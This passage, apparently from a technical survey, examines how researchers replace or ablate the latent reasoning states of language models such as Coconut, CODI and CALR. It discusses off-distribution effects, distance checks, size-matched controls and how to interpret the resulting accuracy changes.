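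The size of the edit may explain the flips at $\alpha = 100$. Suppose the sensitive directions hold 5% of the state's squared length. Removing them changes the state by 22% of its length, but amplifying them a hundredfold adds a vector 22 times as long as the state. Ten random directions out of 768 would hold about 1.3% of the squared length on average, and amplifying them by the same factor adds a vector 11 times as long as the state. Either edit produces a state far outside anything the model has processed before, so the flips are weak evidence of what the directions encode.

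On the graph task, the sensitive directions flipped more answers than random ones at high amplification, in both Coconut and the pause-token model. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent states is a matter of degree, even where removing them does no harm. The experiment shows that the states can steer the answer when amplified, but not whether they do so at their native size. In the Llama pause-token model, the effect appeared only as a sudden jump at $\alpha = 100$, which the researchers suspect is an off-distribution effect.

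### Harmless and harmful divergence

An off-distribution state doesn't always give a misleading result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, defines a state as divergent if it lies outside the set the model naturally produces, and examines when divergence matters.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network gives the same output with or without it. For example, if a layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any displacement $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. This condition is hard to meet in a latent slot, since several parts of the network use the state. Doubling the state vector's length hardly changes the first attention layer's input after normalization, but it does change the running vector that every layer adds to.

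Harmful divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay silent on natural states. They construct a small network whose score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. A positive score means class A. The two natural A states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the two natural B states are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit computes

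$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is zero for all four.

A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B state becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the third unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. The intervention appears to have worked perfectly because the score is 0.5, the same as for a natural A state, but that score comes from a unit that never takes part in recognizing A.

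The same network can also deflate effect sizes. The average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. With Grant and colleagues' weights, all three units output zero for this average, so the network assigns it to class B. Averages over donors that share an intermediate value could fail in the same way, and a researcher who didn't get the predicted answer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the value.

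Some harmful changes affect the output only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and a context input. The patched state gives A when the context input is below 0.75 and C when it is higher, although natural states never give C when the input is below 1. In a latent reasoning model, the later steps and the answer tokens provide such contexts. A replacement may leave the first answer token unchanged but disrupt later ones, or have no effect on short problems but cause errors on longer ones.

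Divergence is common. Grant and colleagues measured it in three widely used intervention methods, and in each one the altered states were further from the natural states than natural states are from each other. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. If the researcher only wants to know whether a model still works when a state is set to zero, an off-distribution state is appropriate. They recommend reporting any divergence that later layers can detect and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

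### Checks on the output, the state and the direction

The easiest check is to read the ablated model's outputs and count the runs that end without an answer, repeat text, or give the wrong type of answer, such as a word when the question asks for a number. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, and 35% of the ablated runs contain no usable answer. The model is right in 62% of the remaining runs (40 out of 65), so most of the drop comes from failures to answer. The researcher should report both accuracies, because the remaining runs may be on easier problems.

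When Viveiros and colleagues disturbed the latent states of the reinforcement-trained Monet, the model sometimes stopped before giving its final answer, so they added the opening words of a concluding sentence and let it finish. Without this step, some replacements would have looked more harmful than they were. The supervised Monet gave its answers in the expected form under every replacement, so missing answers don't explain its 41% result with zeros.

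Another check measures how far the replacement $q$ lies from real states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the native states vary in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(q-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (q-\mu_t)}$$

The test flags values of the distance $D$ above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the model's output. Both thresholds need care with latent states. The squared distance of a native state averages 1 per dimension, so in 768 dimensions a typical native state has a $D$ of about 28 and would itself be flagged. A better threshold would be based on the distances of native states held back from the estimate. A large effect isn't necessarily spurious either, since the replacement may have removed something the model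 needed.

$D$ is also harder to compute for Coconut, because the final normalization fixes one linear combination of the entries and so $\Sigma_t$ has no inverse. The researcher can compute $D$ within the directions along which the states vary, and separately measure how far the replacement lies outside those directions.

The Mahalanobis distance also has a blind spot. The step mean always gets a $D$ of zero, even if it falls in a gap between clusters. In the earlier example with native states at $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, the mean is 4 units from anything real. Comparing distances to the nearest native state avoids this:

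$$\kappa(q) = \frac{\min_{x'} \lVert q - h_t(x')\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{x}\ \min_{x' \neq x} \lVert h_t(x) - h_t(x')\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the replacement is about as close to a real state as real states are to each other. Because damage spreads, the researcher should apply the same test to the states the model computes after the overwrite. A donor's state passes at the step where it is inserted because it is a real state, but combining it with a different question may produce off-distribution states later.

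The last check is a random change of the same size, introduced earlier as a control for specific edits. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) makes this comparison for an image model. For a latent state, the control replaces $h_t$ with

$$h_t + \lVert q - h_t\rVert\, u$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. If the real replacement flips 30% of answers and the control flips 28%, most of the effect is probably general disturbance. If the control flips 3%, the direction of the change matters, although that could still be because it activates a hidden pathway.

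A fully random direction is a weak control. A stricter version draws $u$ from random combinations of differences between native states, so the control moves the state along directions the model uses. Matching the length also helps in interpreting null results. If neither the replacement nor the control changes any answers, the change may have been too small to test anything, as the swaps in LatentChem probably were.

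## What different replacements show on the same model

A size-matched control compares one replacement with a random change. A researcher can learn more by running several replacements on the same model, because each one removes something different from the slot.

### Six replacements in one CODI model

Li and colleagues compared replacements to check that their results didn't depend on zeroing. They overwrote one of the six latent states at a time in a CODI model based on Llama 3 1B. The replacements were zero, the global mean, the step mean, the native state with added noise, and noise around each of the two means. They measured flip rates on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

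On both benchmarks, the steps most sensitive to one replacement were generally the most sensitive to the others too. The absolute flip rates differed, and the weaker or noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers. Li and colleagues conclude that their findings don't come from a particular choice of replacement.

The six-way comparison of replacements supports the paper's claims about steps better than its claims about models. The finding that Coconut is more sensitive than CODI is based on absolute flip rates, which depend on the replacement. The six-way comparison covered only CODI, so the gap between the two models might not hold with a different replacement.

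The six replacements also amount to only three or four different interventions when the noise scale is small or large. If the scale is small, noise around a mean is almost the same as the mean, and added noise leaves the native state almost intact. If the scale is large, the noise dominates whatever it was added to, so all three noise replacements are close to pure noise.

Li and colleagues didn't test resampling. All six of their replacements can be off-distribution, as they concede for zero. The stable profile therefore has two possible explanations. Some steps may hold more important content, or disturbing those steps may do more damage to later computation regardless of their content. Both explanations predict the same ranking of steps under all six replacements. Resampling would help to separate them, because later steps normally process states like the donor's. If the sensitive steps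 stopped being sensitive under resampling, the second explanation would be more likely.

### Is zero equally strong in every model?

Zeroing always moves a state by 100% of its length. Li and colleagues' argument that zero is equally strong in every model therefore works better in relative terms than in absolute terms, where it fails because longer states move further. Adding noise with a fixed scale $\sigma$ moves a state $h$ with $d$ dimensions by a fraction of about $\sigma\sqrt d/\lVert h\rVert$ of its length. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 2,048 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 22.6, which is 75% of a state of length 30 but only 38% of a state of length 60. Zero is therefore fairer than fixed-scale noise for comparing models.

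But models also differ in how much their states vary between problems. If the states at a step have length $R$ and an average cosine similarity $c$ across problems, a typical state lies $R\sqrt{1-c}$ from the step mean. Measured in units of this natural spread, zeroing moves a state by

$$\frac{R}{R\sqrt{1-c}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}}$$

In these units, the distance that zeroing moves a state depends on how similar the states are, not on their length. It is 1.4 units at $c = 0.5$, 4.5 at $c = 0.95$ and 7.1 at $c = 0.98$. Zeroing could therefore affect two models differently even if they rely on their states equally. Replacing a state with the step mean typically moves it by one unit in every model, which is closer to the uniform strength that Li and colleagues want, but it requires a reference set.

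### Content and interface in three visual reasoners

Wei and colleagues did include states from other problems. They tested three systems that learn latent reasoning from images of written derivations:

- **RoT** comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Render-of-Thought*. Its training turns each derivation into an image of a single line of text, and a vision encoder converts the image into a series of vectors. The model first learns to produce latent states that match these vectors. In a second stage it trains only on ending the latent sequence and giving the right answer, so no loss term ties the states to the derivation any longer. In use, it produces 32 latent states and no image.
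- **DLR-SFT** is the supervised version of a system that Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, also train with reinforcement learning. It rounds the image features to entries in a learned codebook. Each entry becomes a new token, which the model predicts in the same way as a word.
- **CALR** is Wei and colleagues' own model, introduced earlier. The version in this test answers with a built-in reader that receives the question, unlike the separate reader in the substitution test.

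The test used 300 problems from the GSM8K-Aug evaluation set. Wei and colleagues replaced the whole latent sequence just before the answer.

| Latent states | RoT (%) | DLR-SFT (%) | CALR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
| From another problem | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| One fixed sequence for all problems | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Random, native length | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Deleted | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
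| Native, but question hidden | 2 | 1 | 61.9 |

RoT's accuracy drops by an average of 0.5 points under the two content interventions (the swap and the fixed sequence) and 42 points under the two interface interventions (random states and deletion). The corresponding effects are 0 and 1.5 points for DLR-SFT, and about 63 points in both cases for CALR.

The names "interface effect" and "content effect" can mislead, because an interface intervention also removes the content. A large interface effect doesn't show that a model depends on the interface unless the content effect is much smaller, as it is in RoT. CALR's two effects are equal, but its accuracy is close to zero under all four replacements and can't fall much further, so the test can't show whether an unfamiliar vector with the right content would also hurt CALR.

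RoT's 42-point interface effect doesn't measure how much the latent states help, either. When Wang and colleagues trained the same base model to answer directly, it scored 26.2% on the full benchmark, compared with 37.8% for RoT. Training with latent states therefore added 11.6 points. RoT falls to 1% without the latent states because it never learned to answer with the slots missing.

Shortening the sequence has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues stopped RoT after 8 latent states, it solved 1.9% of the problems, compared with 11.4% after 16 states and 37.8% after 32. With more than 32, its accuracy slowly declined. RoT more likely needs a sequence of roughly the usual length than any essential reasoning in the 9th to 32nd states, because it does equally well with a fixed sequence that contains nothing about the problem.

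None of the replacements has much effect on DLR-SFT. Its codes do contain reasoning. When Wei and colleagues decoded them into text, the text contained 53% of the problem's arithmetic steps, compared with 13% of another problem's. But the model seems to answer from the question without using this information. The best evidence is the swap, where 93% of the answers stayed the same even though the codes came from another problem. Deletion is weaker evidence because it might trigger a backup that the model doesn't normally use, whereas swapped codes look ordinary but carry the wrong values.

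Hiding the question is less informative for DLR-SFT and RoT than for CALR, because neither was trained without a question. Their drop to 1 or 2% could therefore be inflated in the same way as RoT's drop under deletion. CALR's reader had the question hidden during part of its training, so its 61.9% is easier to interpret.

These replacements also show the limits of a gradient-based measure that requires less computation. Wei and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss on the answer responds to small changes in the latent states, relative to small changes in the question. The ratio was 1.12 for RoT, 0.26 for CALR and 0.13 for DLR-SFT. By this measure, RoT depends most on its latent states, although exchanging them between problems left 98% of its answers unchanged. A gradient covers small changes in every direction, including directions in which real states hardly differ.

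### Replacing states during generation

The experiments in the table don't change how the latent states are produced. Wei and colleagues' other test, mentioned earlier, does. It replaces the earlier blocks in the copy that CALR reads while producing later ones, but not in the copy used for the answer. They ran it on all 1,319 problems with both zeros and swaps, starting at the second, third or fourth block, and averaged the results over the three starting points.

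For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a version of CALR trained only to produce all 32 states in parallel. It never learned to build later blocks on earlier ones.

| Model | What the answer stage reads | Native (%) | Zeros (%) | Another problem's blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALR | all 32 states | 63.8 | 38.7 | 45.4 |
| CALR | last 8 states only | 28.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Parallel training only | all 32 states | 51.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |

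Zeroing lowered CALR's accuracy by 25.1 points and swapping lowered it by 18.4, while the parallel version's accuracy barely fell. This rules out the procedure itself, such as generating in blocks or combining old blocks with new ones, as the cause of the drop. But zeros could still disrupt CALR in ways unrelated to missing information, because CALR uses the earlier blocks. The parallel version apparently doesn't use them, so an unfamiliar vector there wouldn't affect it.

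The gap between zeros and swaps also appeared in two variants of CALR with trainable connections between the latent states and the rest of the model. Zeroing lowered one variant's score by 15.2 points, and swapping lowered it by 13.3. For the other variant, the drops were 6.2 points with zeroing and 3.5 with swapping. A researcher who used only zeros would have overestimated how much each version relies on the content of earlier blocks, but would still have ranked the three versions correctly.

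### Models that must answer through the latent state

In some designs, the latent state is the answer's only source of information, so replacing it should have a large effect. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) introduces one such model, CVRR, which answers questions about images. It starts from the hidden state of the question after the network has combined it with the image. One layer then updates this state three times, rereading the image features each time. Before answering, the model discards the image features and everything it has stored from the combined input, so only the final latent state still carries information about the image.

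On the V* benchmark, CVRR scored 81.2% with its own states. Its accuracy fell to 36.1% with the state from a blank image, 35.6% with noise of the same length, and 14.0% with the state from another example with a different answer.

The effects of missing and false information are unusually easy to tell apart in these figures. A version of CVRR trained without any route for image information scored 37.2%, so that is roughly the score possible from the question alone. Noise and the blank image lower CVRR to about that level, which suggests that they remove the information in the state and do little further damage. The swap lowers the score by about another 22 points because the model answers according to the wrong image.

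Swapping states between examples also changes the question information in the state. To control for this, Park and colleagues used pairs of images from another benchmark, MMVP, where both images in a pair share a question. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. This confirms that the design works as intended, but the drop follows almost automatically from that design. The answer stage receives only the latent state and the question text, so swapping the state while keeping the question exactly reproduces the run on the other image. If the two images call for opposite answers, a model that is right 73.3% of the time without the swap will be right 26.7% of the time with it.

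When Park and colleagues restored the answer stage's access to the combined input, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 44.5% under noise and from 14.0% to 17.4% under the swap. CVRR had not trained with this second route, which may be why it gained so little. UniVLR, an existing visual reasoner that normally has the second route, changed by at most 0.5 points under the same three kinds of replacement. Retrained without that route, it scored 37.7% on V*, down from 82.7%. UniVLR therefore didn't learn to carry the image information in its latent states, even when the answer depended on it.

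Forcing the answer through the latent state doesn't guarantee a large effect. The swap lowered accuracy by 57.1 points with InternVL3-9B as the base model but by only 7.3 points with Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma version scored just 40.3% with its own states, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### Reading patterns of agreement

A rough accounting shows why comparing replacements helps. Suppose the accuracy drop is a sum of separate losses:

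$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{other problem}} &\approx M + F \\
\Delta_{\text{zero or random}} &\approx M + C + U \\
\Delta_{\text{deletion}} &\approx M + C + S
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $M$ is the loss from missing information about the current problem, and $F$ is the loss from false information. $C$ is the loss from removing signals common to all problems, $U$ is the loss from inserting an unfamiliar vector, and $S$ is the loss from removing the positions and the computation done there. These losses interact, so the sums are only a guide.

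Because $M$ appears in every line, the smallest drop is an upper limit on $M$ if none of the other terms is negative. This limit is about zero for RoT and 18.4 points for CALR's earlier blocks during generation. The extra 6.7-point drop from zeroing there equals $C + U - F$, so $C$ and $U$ together come to at least 6.7 points.

The table applies the same reasoning to four patterns.

| Harmful replacements | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
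|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model doesn't use its latent states for these answers | The question supplies the same information and wins any conflict | Blur the numbers in the question, then compare native states with another problem's |
| Only deletion and random states | The model needs its slots, but not this problem's content | The states are too alike for a swap to test the content | Measure their similarity, and enlarge the difference between donor and target |
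| Only zero | The zero vector itself disrupts the computation | Zero removes a common signal that the other replacements keep | Vary length and direction separately |
| All | The answer depends on this problem's content | The model fails whenever the state and the question don't match | Use donors chosen for their intermediate value |

DLR-SFT shows the first pattern. Coconut may show it on the graph task ProsQA, though the evidence comes only from deletion. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports that removing all latent states changed at most 1.0% of predictions in models based on GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers directly, so badly formatted output can't have hidden an effect. To find out whether the latent states are a second source of information already in the prompt, a researcher has to weaken the prompt, as Cywinski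 and colleagues did in CODI by averaging it over different numbers. If DLR-SFT's prompt were weakened and neither the problem's own codes nor another problem's restored any accuracy, the model would probably not be using its codes at all.

RoT is the clearest case of the second pattern. Wang and colleagues found that its later latent states become almost identical within a sequence, which makes collapse across problems plausible too. If the states hardly differ between problems and exchanging them changes almost no answers, then any small differences between them have little effect on the answers in the native run. But such a collapse would weaken the evidence that RoT would ignore informative states if it had them. Multiplying the difference between donor and target by 2, 5 or 10 would test that claim. The test should include random changes of the same length as a control, because large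 multiples soon leave the range of real states.

The third pattern resembles Monet's result on VisCoT, where zeros did far more damage than noise, unrelated states or skipped slots. Unlike a native state, a zero vector has no length and doesn't point in the direction that native states share. To test these two differences separately, the researcher can use the step mean shrunk to a thousandth of its length, which keeps the shared direction, and a random vector of native length, which doesn't. If only the shrunken mean is harmful, the model has trouble with very short vectors. If only the random vector is harmful, the model either depends on the shared direction or can't process an unfamiliar one. In a model that normalizes its inputs, the first layer can restore a short vector to ordinary length, so the researcher should try several degrees of shrinking.

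When every replacement lowers performance, as in CALR, a drop doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning was lost. A model could fail whenever its state doesn't fit the question, even if it never calculates with the state's content. Donor states from a different question with the same intermediate value can test for this, because they create a mismatch without changing the value. CALR passed this test and also gave the predicted new answers when the value changed.

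Results can also fall between these patterns. Jin and colleagues trained a Coconut model on two-option math questions, then replaced its latent states with zeros, a mean, or noise scaled to the states' length. At the end of training, zeros turned 8.1% of the model's correct answers wrong and 18.0% of its wrong answers correct. The corresponding figures were 6.7% and 15.5% for the mean, and 7.8% and 16.2% for noise. The model's native accuracy was about 87%, so zeros, the mean and noise changed roughly 9%, 8% and 9% of all answers. Random swaps changed 11%, as reported earlier.

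The close agreement suggests that none of the replacements causes much damage of its own. By the accounting above, losing the problem's own information lowers accuracy by at most about 4 points, the net drop under mean replacement. With two options, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer corrects it. Noise corrected nearly as many answers as zeros did, so the corrections may only mean that the model was less certain where it was wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude from them that native states sometimes interfere with a correct prediction, which may also be true. The same comparison on the open version of the questions would help distinguish these explanations, because a random change there would seldom produce the right number.
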